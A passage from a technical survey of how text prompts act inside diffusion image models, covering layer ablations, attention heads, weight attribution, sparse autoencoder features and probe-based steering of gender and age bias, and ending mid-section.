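In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated a block's use of text from its other computations. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image on 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, either removing one block, setting its text vectors to zero, or doubling them. They then had another AI model answer questions about the pictures.

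Removing a middle block usually did little harm, but the first and last few blocks mattered, as did block 18 in FLUX, in agreement with *Stable Flow*. Setting a block's text vectors to zero did more damage than removing the block, especially in roughly the first 20 blocks. This seems paradoxical, because a removed block can't read the text either.

The likely explanation is that bypassing a block leaves the text unchanged for later blocks, while zeroing the text sends zeros into all of them. Setting the text to zero at block 5 would then remove most of the prompt from block 5 onwards. In a cross-attention model, the same operation would affect only one layer, and the others would still receive the full prompt. The effect measured for an early block therefore includes everything that later blocks would have done with the text.

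Doubling the text vectors in certain blocks made pictures match their prompts better. A version that concentrates on selected blocks and tokens raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score on GenEval, a test of objects, colours, counts and positions, from 66.4% to 71.6%. Doubling may help the original prompt last longer, because the doubled vectors pass to later blocks, where new additions change them proportionally less. It probably doesn't work by strengthening the text's effect on the image within the doubled block, because these models rescale each vector to a standard size before computing its key and value, which cancels the doubling.

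### When the text changes from block to block

*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) gives a reason why preserving prompt information deeper into the network would help. Diffusion transformers are trained only to reduce errors in the image, so nothing directly requires their text vectors to keep describing the prompt. The researchers trained small classifiers to identify a token's category, such as noun, adjective, spatial word or numeral, from its vector. Accuracy fell steadily with depth in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and fastest for spatial words.

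Detecting that a token is a noun doesn't require identifying it as "dog", so these classifiers can't show that the deeper vectors have lost the word's specific meaning. In a second, more informative experiment, adding the early text vectors back in later blocks, after rotating and rescaling them to fit, raised overall GenEval scores by 6.48% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.64% for FLUX. In a pilot test, adding early vectors from a different prompt pushed the image towards that prompt's material or number of objects. Later blocks can evidently still use information about the original wording when it is added back.

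This affects how to interpret attention contributions in FLUX. In PixArt-α, the contribution of "Van Gogh" in block 20 comes from a vector that the text encoder fixed in advance, although the attention weights also depend on the partly generated image. In FLUX, a small contribution in a late block may mean that the block doesn't use the name, or that the vector at the name's position no longer encodes it. If the contribution is large, part of it may be information that entered the token's vector from the image and is now being added back.

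A concept can also move to tokens that don't name it, and a measure limited to the concept's own words then misses it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found an extreme case in Qwen-Image. This model's text encoder is a chat model, so the software wraps each prompt in a chat template, and five template tokens remain after the prompt. On short prompts of about eight tokens, these five received 76% of the attention from image tokens to text. The template tokens' share was 92% in FLUX.2, which keeps 33 of them, and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo. With prompts of about 82 tokens, the share in Qwen-Image fell to 29%, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

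The template tokens contain little about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. Li and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts and substituted the average into 40 other prompts, and the resulting images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the normal ones. The template tokens become important inside the denoising network. For the prompt "An apple", the apple stayed largely intact when the template tokens could not attend to the prompt. It disappeared when they could not attend to the image in the first two blocks, but blocking this attention in the first block alone had little effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in block 1, that the template tokens get it from the image in block 2, and that later blocks get it from the template tokens.

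Li and colleagues also copied queries, keys and values from a run with "A banana" into the apple run, one attention head after another. A banana appeared after about 18% of the model's 1,440 heads when they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, but not when they started with those that attended most. Each transplant also copied the image tokens' queries, keys and values, so this doesn't show that the template tokens encode the banana. As in causal tracing, part of the object may have come from the banana run's picture. When they transplanted only the template tokens' vectors, the picture changed early but never became a banana. They accept that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, carry part of the object's identity.

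Switching heads off avoids the copying problem. Li and colleagues switched off 288 heads in Qwen-Image-2512, an updated version of the model, during the last 80% of the steps. The GenEval score fell from 76.1 to 75.5 when they chose the heads that attended most to the prompt, to 69.6 when they chose those that attended most to the template, and to 51.3 when they chose heads at random. The heads that attended most to the prompt were therefore nearly dispensable in these later steps, though the prompt tends to matter most in the early ones. But removing the heads that attended most to the template also did much less damage than removing random ones, because a random choice includes heads that connect one part of the picture with another, and losing even a few of those broke the image into incoherent patches.

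## Heads, directions and single weights inside the layers

Li and colleagues sorted the heads in Qwen-Image by whether they attended to the prompt or to the template, regardless of the prompt's subject. Heads may also specialise by subject, so that one responds mainly to colours and another mainly to animals. If so, a researcher could change a colour without disturbing everything else the layer adds. Researchers have studied even smaller units in the same hope, including directions within a head, single weights, and patterns of activation that recur in several layers.

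### Heads

In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues scored each of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 128 cross-attention heads for each of 34 visual concepts, such as colour, animals, material and weather. A language model supplied ten words per concept, for example "wood" and "glass" for material.

1. The model generates a picture from one of 2,100 varied prompts.
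2. At each of the 50 steps, the program draws one word at random for every concept. It then computes how much attention each head would give to these 34 words at each image position.
3. It averages the attention over positions. The concept with the highest average gains one point for that head.

Each head gets 105,000 points spread over the 34 concepts. A concept's points in all 128 heads, rescaled to average 1, form its head relevance vector. Counting points works better than adding up attention weights, because raw attention scores are typically up to eight times larger in some heads than in others, and those heads would dominate the sum.

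The score measures how well a head's queries match words for the concept. Like an attention map, it ignores the value vectors.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues multiplied the attention weights for the prompt's words by −2 in a growing number of heads. A copper object stopped looking like copper after 11 heads when they started with those most relevant to material, but the copper was still visible after 71 when they started with the least relevant. They then plotted the CLIP score against the number of altered heads and measured the area between the curves for the two orders. This area averaged 10.1 over six concepts, compared with 0.6 for random orders. The random orders varied a lot. For material, one of the three reached 5.9, close to the 6.6 of the relevance order.

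For five of the nine concepts tested, the prompts contained words that had not been used in the scoring, such as "turquoise" for colour. The scores therefore apply to more than the ten words used to compute them.

Multiplying by −2 makes a head subtract twice what it would have added, which does more than switch it off. In two examples with other factors, the weakening worked well once the factor was below zero. So multiplying 11 heads by −2 is enough to remove copper from the image, but the copper might well remain if those heads added nothing.

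A second use of the scores gives better evidence that heads differ by subject. Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when a prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. Park and colleagues multiplied the attention to "lavender" in each head by twice the head's colour score minus its plant score. Over ten ambiguous cases, the share of images that people judged to show the wrong meaning fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. The word and its text vector stayed the same, so the change came from reweighting the heads' attention to it.

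The larger SDXL also has heads that matter more for some concepts than others, but removing a sofa took 211 of its 1,300 heads. Selecting heads also improves attention maps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* kept only the 20–25% of heads with the highest relevance scores and outlined objects better than DAAM, which adds up the maps from all heads.

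#### Sensitive heads in FLUX

Zhang and colleagues looked for important heads in FLUX.1-dev, which has 1,368 heads (24 in each of 57 blocks). They defined a head's sensitivity to a word as the average attention the word receives from the 5% of image positions that attend to it most. Averaging over the whole image would dilute the score for a small object. Across 1,500 prompts covering 100 kinds of object, the top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity.

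Sensitivity differs from relevance because a head that attends strongly to every noun will be sensitive to all of them, whereas the relevance score compares concepts within a head.

Zhang and colleagues then set the image's attention to the word "nude" to zero in some of the heads. In their example images, blocking the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity. Blocking the least sensitive 99% did not, which suggests that the remaining heads, about 14, are enough for the word to take effect. The result covers only one concept. The comparison is also uneven, because the most sensitive heads hold most of the attention by definition, so blocking 5% of them can remove more attention than blocking hundreds of others.

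A larger test gave less clear results. Zhang and colleagues built a safety filter that detects risky words by their pattern of sensitivity across all the heads, then reduces attention to them, using a looser threshold in heads especially sensitive to the risk. On 100 explicit prompts, the filter left 45.9% of the sexual images that FLUX normally produced, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method. Some failures may come from the detection step, so they don't show that the heads were the wrong ones.

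*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) instead uses linear probes to look for heads in joint-attention models that encode whether a requested concept is present. A successful probe would show that a head contains this information, but not that the generated image depends on it.

### Directions within a head

Relevance and sensitivity measure how much each position reads from a word, but not what the head then adds to the image. To study what the head adds, *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each head's value matrix by its part of the output projection. The resulting matrix turns a text vector into an addition to the image. It is the same at every step and for every picture, so one can analyse it without generating anything.

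Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into simple components:

$$W_O^h W_V^h = \sum_i \sigma_i\, v_i\, u_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a unit direction among text vectors, each $v_i$ is a unit direction among image vectors, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the component's strength. The $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_i$. To apply a component, the head projects the text vector onto $u_i$, multiplies the resulting length by $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of $v_i$ to the image vector. Each $u_i$ therefore represents one thing the head can detect in a word, and $v_i$ represents the resulting change to the image.

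Suppose the combined matrix turns a text vector $(x, y)$ into $(x, y, x-y)$, as the output projection in the toy example did with its values. This matrix has two components.

| | Text direction | Strength | Image direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.73 | (0.41, −0.41, 0.82) |
| Component 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |

To score the components for a concept, Bae and colleagues take two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", and average the text vectors of each prompt over its tokens. The score of component $i$ is

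$$\sigma_i\left(\bar c_{\text{concept}}\cdot u_i - \bar c_{\text{base}}\cdot u_i\right)$$

If adding "Van Gogh" changes the average by (1, 0), component 1 scores 1.73 × 0.71 = 1.22 and component 2 scores 0.71. Deleting component 1 changes what the head adds for the style from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), but it also affects other words. A text vector of (0, 1), which has nothing to do with Van Gogh, produced (0, 1, −1) before the deletion and now produces (0.5, 0.5, 0), the same output as for the style.

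In the real model, Bae and colleagues rank the components of all the heads together by the size of their scores and delete the top few per cent. The score ignores attention because it is averaged over tokens, so a component may rank highly even in a head that hardly ever attends to the artist's name. Similarly, a head may be highly relevant but add little. The attention contribution accounts for both how much a head attends to a token and what it adds as a result, but only for whole tokens.

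In examples from Stable Diffusion 2.1, deleting the top 15–20% of components removed the concept, while deleting more than 30% could spoil the image. Bae and colleagues also generated images using only a concept's components. For neon light, these images showed glowing outlines without much of a scene, but for nudity they showed complete human figures. Van Gogh and Monet shared some components. The useful components did not always have the largest singular values, so looking only for the strongest directions in a head would miss some of them.

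The most thorough test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and prompts that tend to produce nudity. Deleting 20% of the components reduced the share of prompts that led to detected nudity from 25.0% to 4.2% on I2P, a standard collection of risky prompts. On one version of Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts are designed to defeat safety measures, the share fell from 97.9% to 41.1%. The strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which guides the whole image away from unsafe content without locating that content, reduced the share to 2.3% on I2P and about 19% on that version of Ring-A-Bell.

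Bae and colleagues conclude that concepts occupy low-dimensional subspaces. Their evidence shows that the selected directions affect nudity, but these directions make up a fifth of everything cross-attention can write to the image, which isn't a very precise location. They also argue that scaling 10% of the components gives finer control than scaling 10% of the heads, but they compare the two only with example images, so it is hard to tell how large or general the advantage is.

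### Single weights

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, scored individual weights throughout the U-Net. Let $J(w)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $w$ produces a concept. The obvious way to score a weight is to set it to zero and see how much $J$ falls, but no one can do this separately for hundreds of millions of weights. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the fall from the slope of $J$ instead. If $S$ is a small set of weights and $\tilde w$ is the model with those weights set to zero, then

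$$J(w) - J(\tilde w) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Each term is the score of one weight. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1, so removing it should lower $J$ by about 0.1. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all the weights. To check the estimate, Nguyen and colleagues removed small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes correlated well with the real ones.

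To erase a concept, they let $J$ be the squared difference between the network's noise estimates for the concept's prompt and for an empty prompt. If this difference is zero, the prompt has no effect. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero.

In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, by removing about 0.1% of the weights. An image classifier checked 500 pictures of each kind. The team also compared different parts of the network. The table gives the percentage of pictures the classifier recognised, averaged over the ten erasures.

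| Where they removed weights | Erased object | The other nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual connections | 19.0 | 20.9 |

Removing weights from feed-forward layers erased the target object almost completely and moderately harmed other objects. Removing them from cross-attention layers erased less and did more harm, so choosing a different number of weights probably wouldn't close the gap. This is compatible with the success of prompt swapping, because a cross-attention layer may control whether "parachute" reaches the picture while its individual weights also process many other words.

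Nguyen and colleagues take the results as evidence that knowledge is localised in a small number of weights. Attacks on the edited model suggest that some of it remains elsewhere. After the relevant weights were removed, another program searched for prompts that would bring nudity back and succeeded in 68–69% of cases. The figures for churches were 40% and 48%, depending on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that several other erasure methods did worse, but a model that had lost the concept should not be able to produce it for any prompt.

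#### Weights that suppress a concept

Some weights have negative scores, which means that removing them should make the concept stronger. Causal tracing and prompt swapping look for layers that supply a concept, so they are not designed to find weights that suppress one. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues measured $J$ by how well the model removed noise from five real photographs of the object, then set the weights with the most negative scores to zero.

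In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of recognisable pictures rose from 7.2% to 27.6% for cassette players, from 69.0% to 98.2% for chain saws and from 76.2% to 93.8% for churches. It fell by 0.4 to 4 percentage points for the other objects. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share rose from 63.2% to 96.4% for parachutes, but only from 15.6% to 18.6% for cassette players.

These weights suppress the concept in the sense that it appears more reliably without them. But suppression need not be their normal role. A weight that helps to draw radios, for example, might make a cassette player look more like a radio. Removing the weights that hurt performance on five photographs is also a crude way of training on those photographs, so part of the gain may come from matching a typical view of the object.

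Nguyen and colleagues also strengthened the suppressing weights. Multiplying them by 1.5 left recognition of the target objects unchanged at about 78%, while multiplying by 2 cut it to 3.5%. Multiplying by 3 also halved recognition of the other objects. The effect on pictures is therefore far from proportional to the change in the weights, although the scores are calculated on the assumption that it is. The scores are more useful for ranking weights than for predicting how much a picture will change.

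### Neurons in the located layers

Basu and colleagues also tried to narrow down the layers that LocoGen had found for style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The key and value matrices in those layers turn each text vector into 1,280 numbers, which Basu and colleagues call neurons.

For each artist, they computed these numbers at the last token of the subject, for prompts with and without the artist's name. They then calculated a z-score for each neuron by comparing the difference between the two groups with the variation within them. During generation, they set the 30, 50 or 100 neurons with the largest z-scores to zero.

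As Basu and colleagues removed more neurons, the styles became weaker and CLIP scores for "style of" the artist fell, but so did image quality. They suggest the neurons may also carry other visual attributes, but they don't measure the loss in quality. The prompts used to rank the neurons included the test prompts, so it is unclear how well removing the chosen neurons would work on new prompts. Removing 100 random neurons would be a useful comparison, since losing any 8% of a layer's keys or values could damage a style.

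Neurons in attention layers also call for caution because different sets of neurons can produce the same pictures. A head's attention weights depend on its queries and keys only through their dot products, so rotating both in the same way doesn't change the pictures. Rotating the values and undoing the rotation in the output projection doesn't change them either. But each neuron in the rotated model is a mixture of the old ones, so a ranking would pick out different mixtures. Bae and colleagues' components don't have this problem, because the rotation doesn't change the combined matrix.

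Feed-forward layers, by contrast, apply a non-linear function to each hidden neuron separately, so rotating the neurons generally changes what the layer does. This may help explain why removing single weights worked best there, but it can't be the only reason, because self-attention allows the same rotations as cross-attention and still gave better results than cross-attention did.

### Features learned by a sparse autoencoder

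If the existing neurons are mixtures, one can train a second network to separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j s_j f_j$$

The directions $f_j$, called features, are the same for all pictures, and most of the activations $s_j$ are zero at any given position. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features, in the hope that each feature will represent something recognisable, such as fur.

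*One-Step is Enough* trained a separate autoencoder for each of several blocks in SDXL Turbo. Each dictionary numbers its features independently, so features can't be matched across blocks by number. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained a single dictionary on four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps. It has 10,240 features, of which at most 20 are active at each image position. Because the blocks differ in the size and distribution of their activations, a small adapter adjusts each block's activations before they reach the shared dictionary. Another component corrects for differences between steps.

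The dictionary accounts for about 60% of the variance in what the blocks add to the image. Separate dictionaries for SDXL Turbo accounted for about 51%, but the figures are not directly comparable because SDXL Turbo is a one-step model. The unexplained variance is a limitation in either case, because a concept might partly depend on it.

Lei and Yao find a concept's features by comparing prompts that differ only in the concept. A feature's score is its share of the total activation with the concept minus its share without it, averaged over steps. They exclude features that are active almost all the time, keep the ten highest-scoring in each block, and subtract those features' directions from the block's output during generation.

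On a set of 142 risky prompts, the method reduced the number of images with detected nudity from 59 to 1, and the one remaining detection was a bare foot. It also suppressed most of 16 other concepts in example images, but it made some informative mistakes.

- One feature responded to horses, cats and dogs alike, with its activity concentrated on the body. Suppressing it for the sake of one animal can therefore affect the others.
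- Removing a horse or a motorcycle sometimes produced a person with a similar outline.
- Removing a green truck left the colour behind, which then appeared in the background.

Styles were harder to remove. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 50 per block weakened five styles, including Van Gogh's and Monet's, but did not fully remove them. The styles faded much more when the test used the same prompts that were used to choose the features. Lei and Yao conclude that the difficulty is finding the right features. The result also suggests that the features found for a style depend on the scenes in the prompts.

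The choice of features also depends on the random seed. Two sets of ten features, chosen for the same object with different seeds, shared about seven features on average. Their average overlap, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets, was 0.525. Lei and Yao average over several seeds to reduce this dependence.

The shared dictionary is most useful for following a concept through the network. For most concepts, block down.2.1 had the largest share of the activation at first, but its share then fell while those of the middle block and up.0.1 grew. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, a feature that was prominent in down.2.1 faded as another became active in up.0.1. This fits the earlier finding in SDXL Turbo that removing down.2.1 changes the composition and removing up.0.1 changes colours and textures. However, training explicitly pushed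 the blocks to use similar features, so a feature's presence in two blocks is partly a result of the method.

### Cleaner control or smaller effects

No study compares all these units on the same model and concept. Two can be compared indirectly because Bae et al. and Nguyen et al. both tried to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and both included RECE, a weight-editing method. The table shows the nudity remaining after each intervention as a ratio to the nudity remaining after RECE in the same study, so lower is better.

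| Prompts | Removing 20% of cross-attention components | Removing 0.075% of single weights |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| MMA (automated attack) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ring-A-Bell | about 4 | 1.3 |

The studies count nudity differently, one by prompt and the other by exposed body part, so only large differences between their results are informative. Still, removing a tiny share of single weights worked better on all three sets than removing a fifth of the components. It also did little damage, since the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.30.

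Finer units can give cleaner control, but the type of layer seems to matter more than the size of the unit, at least for objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Removing individual weights from cross-attention did much more harm to other objects than removing them from feed-forward layers. The benefit of finer units is less clear for styles. Using fifty features per block did not remove them, and dropping neurons weakened them but also damaged the rest of the picture.

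Some of the other methods can make a small effect look large. Park and colleagues reversed and doubled each head's effect instead of switching it off. Lei and Yao subtracted up to about ten times what a feature was contributing, with a cap on the total change. Changes this large can cancel contributions from elsewhere in the network, so the concept may disappear even if the chosen heads or features supplied only a small part of it.

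## Probing for details the prompt leaves open

Most of the experiments so far start from a concept named in the prompt, such as a style, an object or a word on a sign. But "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender, age or hair colour, and each picture still has to show them. The results are often lopsided. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, generated 200 images for each of 3,217 gender-neutral prompts with five models. Women appeared mostly in caring roles, and men in technical or physical work.

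Prompt swapping can't show where a model determines a detail that the prompt leaves open, such as a person's gender. To test a layer's effect on gender, an experimenter would have to give that layer a prompt that specifies it, like "a photo of a woman". A change in the picture would show that the layer can use gender information from a prompt, but the gender may come from somewhere else when the prompt doesn't specify it.

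### Training a probe for each layer and step

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from a layer's activations, avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt alone. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion's self-attention outputs to outline the main object in the picture. The outlines matched a segmentation model's well, with an overlap score of 0.85 out of 1 at the last of 15 steps. The score was already 0.84 by step 5, when the picture still looked like noise to a human. Probes on a network with random weights scored at most 0.30, so the probes on Stable Diffusion were detecting something the network had learned. In *Balancing Act* (2024), a linear classifier trained on only 500 examples identified gender from the U-Net's middle activations with over 90% accuracy at most steps.

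Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, used probes to compare layers.

1. The model generates pictures from open prompts, such as "a headshot of a person", while the program saves the activations of each attention layer at each step.
2. An image classifier labels the finished pictures, for example as men or women.
3. For every layer and step, the program averages the activations over all image positions and trains a logistic regression to predict the label.

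If $\bar h$ is the averaged activation, the probe's estimate of the probability that the picture will show a man is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot \bar h + b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ and $\bar h = (1, 0.5)$. The sum in the exponent is then 1.5, and the probability is 0.82. The researchers rank the layers by how often their probes are right.

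Averaging discards information about where in the picture a cue occurs, but storing every position for about 3,000 pictures would take roughly 183 gigabytes for a single layer. Some prompts were also not fully open, because Stable Diffusion produced so few old people that the researchers added prompts such as "a person with gray hair".

### Why self-attention is easier to read

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes after self-attention layers predicted gender considerably better than probes after cross-attention layers. Both kinds worked best near the middle block.

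Part of this gap follows from how the two layers work. The value vectors in cross-attention come from the text, so for a given prompt they are the same in every picture. After averaging over positions, the output of one head is

$$W_O \sum_j \bar a_j v_j$$

where $\bar a_j$ is the average weight on token $j$. Pictures of men and women can therefore differ here only if words like "photo" and "person" receive different average amounts of attention. A self-attention layer computes its values from the picture itself, so its output can contain much more information about the person taking shape. (This assumes that the probes read what each layer adds, as the layer names in the study suggest, and not the image vectors after the addition.) Self-attention would have this advantage even if some other layer had settled the person's gender.

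The peak near the middle is also ambiguous. In *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used activations from diffusion transformers to match corresponding parts of different objects. Performance rose towards the middle of the network and then fell. Adding a trainable linear layer improved the later layers most, so those layers still held much of the information, but in a form that was harder to read. They didn't test U-Nets or gender, but their results show that a peak can mark where information is easiest to read, which isn't necessarily where the network determines it.

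### Steering the model towards another choice

A probe can also succeed on information the model doesn't use, as Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Some of it may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes read the relevant information in two models that handle text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along the probe's direction, which tests whether the model uses that information, had a selective effect only in Chameleon-7B.

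Zaleska and colleagues therefore used their probes for steering. They rescaled $w$ to length one and added a multiple of it to the layer's activations at every image position. In the example above, moving the activations two units against $w$ lowers the sum from 1.5 to about −3 and the estimated probability of a man from 0.82 to 0.05. Steering tests whether the picture also changes. The researchers steered only the run with the prompt, so classifier-free guidance enlarges the effect.

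For each batch of pictures, the program chose a direction at random, such as towards men or towards women. If steering works, the pictures should divide evenly between the options. The bias score is the distance between the actual and target proportions, so lower is better. For instance, a 90:10 split between men and women differs from an even split by 0.4 in each proportion, so its score is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.57$. The table gives the bias scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

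| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For a single prompt, a gender score of 0.365 corresponds to a split of about 76:24, and 0.085 to about 56:44. Steering after self-attention was much more effective for gender and age, and moderately so for race. Changing the information that the probes found changes the person in the picture, so the model uses that information to generate the image.

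It's less clear that the self-attention layer itself is responsible. Both layers in a block add to the same image vectors, so a vector added after self-attention is still in the sum after cross-attention. The main difference is that the cross-attention layer in between computes its queries from the steered image. Much of the advantage may come from the direction of the added vector, since a probe with better information finds a better direction. The gender results support this reading. The similarity between steered and original pictures was 0.856 after self-attention and 0.863 after cross-attention, so steering after cross-attention changed the pictures about as much but had less effect on gender. Adding the self-attention probe's vector after the cross-attention layer would show how much of the advantage comes from the direction and how much from the location.

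A competing method called DiffLens, which changes features found by a sparse autoencoder in the middle block, got lower bias scores for gender (0.046) and age (0.049) but a higher one for race (0.401). Good steering evidently doesn't require a vector from a self-attention probe. Zaleska and colleagues also steered ten blocks of FLUX, which raised the share of women from 61% to 98% in one direction and the share of men from 39% to 95% in the other. This shows that steering works with joint attention, but FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers to compare. (The same study compares steering the selected layers with steering random ones or all of them, which is a test of the layer ranking.)

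The researchers fine-tuned the model by generating pictures from explicit prompts such as "a face of a young doctor" and training it to produce them from the open version, "a face of a doctor". They trained only small LoRA matrices in the chosen layers. Fine-tuning self-attention worked better for gender, while fine-tuning cross-attention worked better for age and race. The differences in the table are all small compared with the effect of steering, and fine-tuning self-attention made the age bias slightly worse.

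### What the noise decides and what the words decide

Zaleska and colleagues argue that cross-attention doesn't push the image toward either gender when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the starting noise must determine the gender. In their account, the noise contains scattered cues by chance, perhaps a hint of long hair in one place and of lipstick in another. Self-attention then passes information between these places until they are consistent with a single person.

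This is plausible, since self-attention is the main way for distant parts of the picture to influence each other. But neither probing nor steering tests this exchange directly. A more direct test would be to block attention between regions of the face in the early steps and see whether conflicting cues, such as a beard and lipstick, both remain in the final image more often.

The claim that cross-attention is neutral is harder to accept. Suppose that "a photo of a doctor" produces 90 men and 10 women from 100 noise samples. Only the noise can explain which ten pictures show women, since the text is the same each time, but the text may well explain why there are ten rather than fifty. Probes trained on these pictures can't detect the text's influence because they learn only from differences between the pictures.

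Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Strike a POSE* that words in a prompt affect details they don't mention. They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in whether a man or a woman was doing a job. In all four models they tested, the men were more often doing the work and the women more often idle or posing. The gender word caused this difference, even though neither prompt mentioned posture.

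Researchers disagree about whether biased defaults come mainly from the text encoder or the denoising network. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) reviews evidence that pictures become fairer after either removing biased directions from the text embedding or changing particular dimensions in the middle of the U-Net. *LightFair* (2025) measured bias at both stages and concluded that the text encoder introduces it and the denoising network amplifies it. If the prompt's words determine how often each attribute appears by default, that may help explain why fine-tuning cross-attention worked better for age and race. Such fine-tuning changes what a word like "doctor" produces by default, and the key and value matrices of cross-attention are a natural place to make that change.

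### Stated and unstated attributes

An attribute is easier to recover from cross-attention when the prompt states it. Liu and colleagues tested attention maps for ten animals as well as for colours. For the five animals they report, accuracy averaged about 95% from the cross-attention map of the animal's name and 50% from self-attention maps, where guessing would give 10%. Self-attention maps did better on animals than on colours, probably because a horse and a sheep have different outlines. *Face Time Traveller* (2026) found a similar contrast for faces with age and gender stated in the prompt.

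These studies measure different things, so together they don't show that cross-attention handles stated attributes and self-attention handles unstated ones. Liu and colleagues classified attention weights with a small two-layer network, while Zaleska and colleagues used linear probes on activations. Zaleska and colleagues also plotted probe accuracy for explicit prompts, and they describe accuracy as generally higher for self-attention without limiting this to open prompts. If self-attention leads for both kinds of prompt, its lead can't be evidence of a special role in unstated choices.

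Zaleska and colleagues tested the difference more directly by training probes to tell whether activations came from an open prompt whose picture happened to show, say, a man, or from the explicit prompt "a photo of a man". On new examples, the probes were right 62% of the time for men, 71% for women, 57% for sad people and 89% for younger people, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for implicit choices and explicit instructions.

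However, the pictures themselves may differ. For example, "A photo of a younger person" might produce more small children than an open prompt whose picture a classifier happens to label as young. A probe could detect that difference even if the mechanism were the same. The steering results also suggest considerable overlap between explicit-prompt and open-prompt probes. With the same layers and strength, vectors from explicit-prompt probes reduced the gender bias to 0.087, and those from open-prompt probes reduced it to 0.089. The open-prompt vectors kept the pictures closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.883 against 0.850. The gender scores in the study's main comparison with other methods are identical to those of the explicit-prompt version, so the best-known result doesn't seem to depend on studying open prompts.

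### Making a choice or overriding it

The steering began only after the first 15 steps, because the probes were less accurate before then. The person's gender may already be fixed by that point. *Critical windows* (2024) took portraits of laboratory technicians generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, added noise to them and denoised them again with the same model. With noise up to level 80 on the study's scale, the new picture showed the same gender more than 80% of the time. At level 84 this fell to about half the time, so gender is fixed within a narrow range of noise levels.

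Chakraborty and colleagues found that the layout is largely fixed in the first 10–20% of steps, and that gender becomes recognisable at about the same time. When they switched the prompt from one gender to the other after the early steps, the second gender appeared in only 50–81% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. In PixArt-Σ, a relative of PixArt-α, gender formed later.

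The first 15 of 50 steps are 30% of the run. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes its choices at a similar stage, the steering often reverses a choice that the model has already made. This would also explain why late steering preserved the structure of the original picture. Steering a layer can be a good way to reverse a choice even if the choice wasn't made there. Similarly, restoring one cross-attention output repaired WaLa's sphere, although changing any single output wasn't enough to break it.

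Other unstated details may become fixed sooner. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used their probes to change self-attention outputs in the first five of 15 steps, which moved the main object to a different part of the picture. The median overlap between the object's final outline and its new target was 0.69, against 0.46 for the baseline. Changes in later steps could not move the object effectively. The early changes acted while the layout was still forming, so they are better evidence that self-attention activations help to settle an object's position than late steering is for gender.

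## How class labels enter, with and without cross-attention

Cross-attention sets how much each image position takes from each word of a text prompt. A class label supplies only one token, so every position gives that token full weight and receives the same input from it. The image still has a malamute in one place and snow in another, so other layers must produce that difference.

### Cross-attention with a single token

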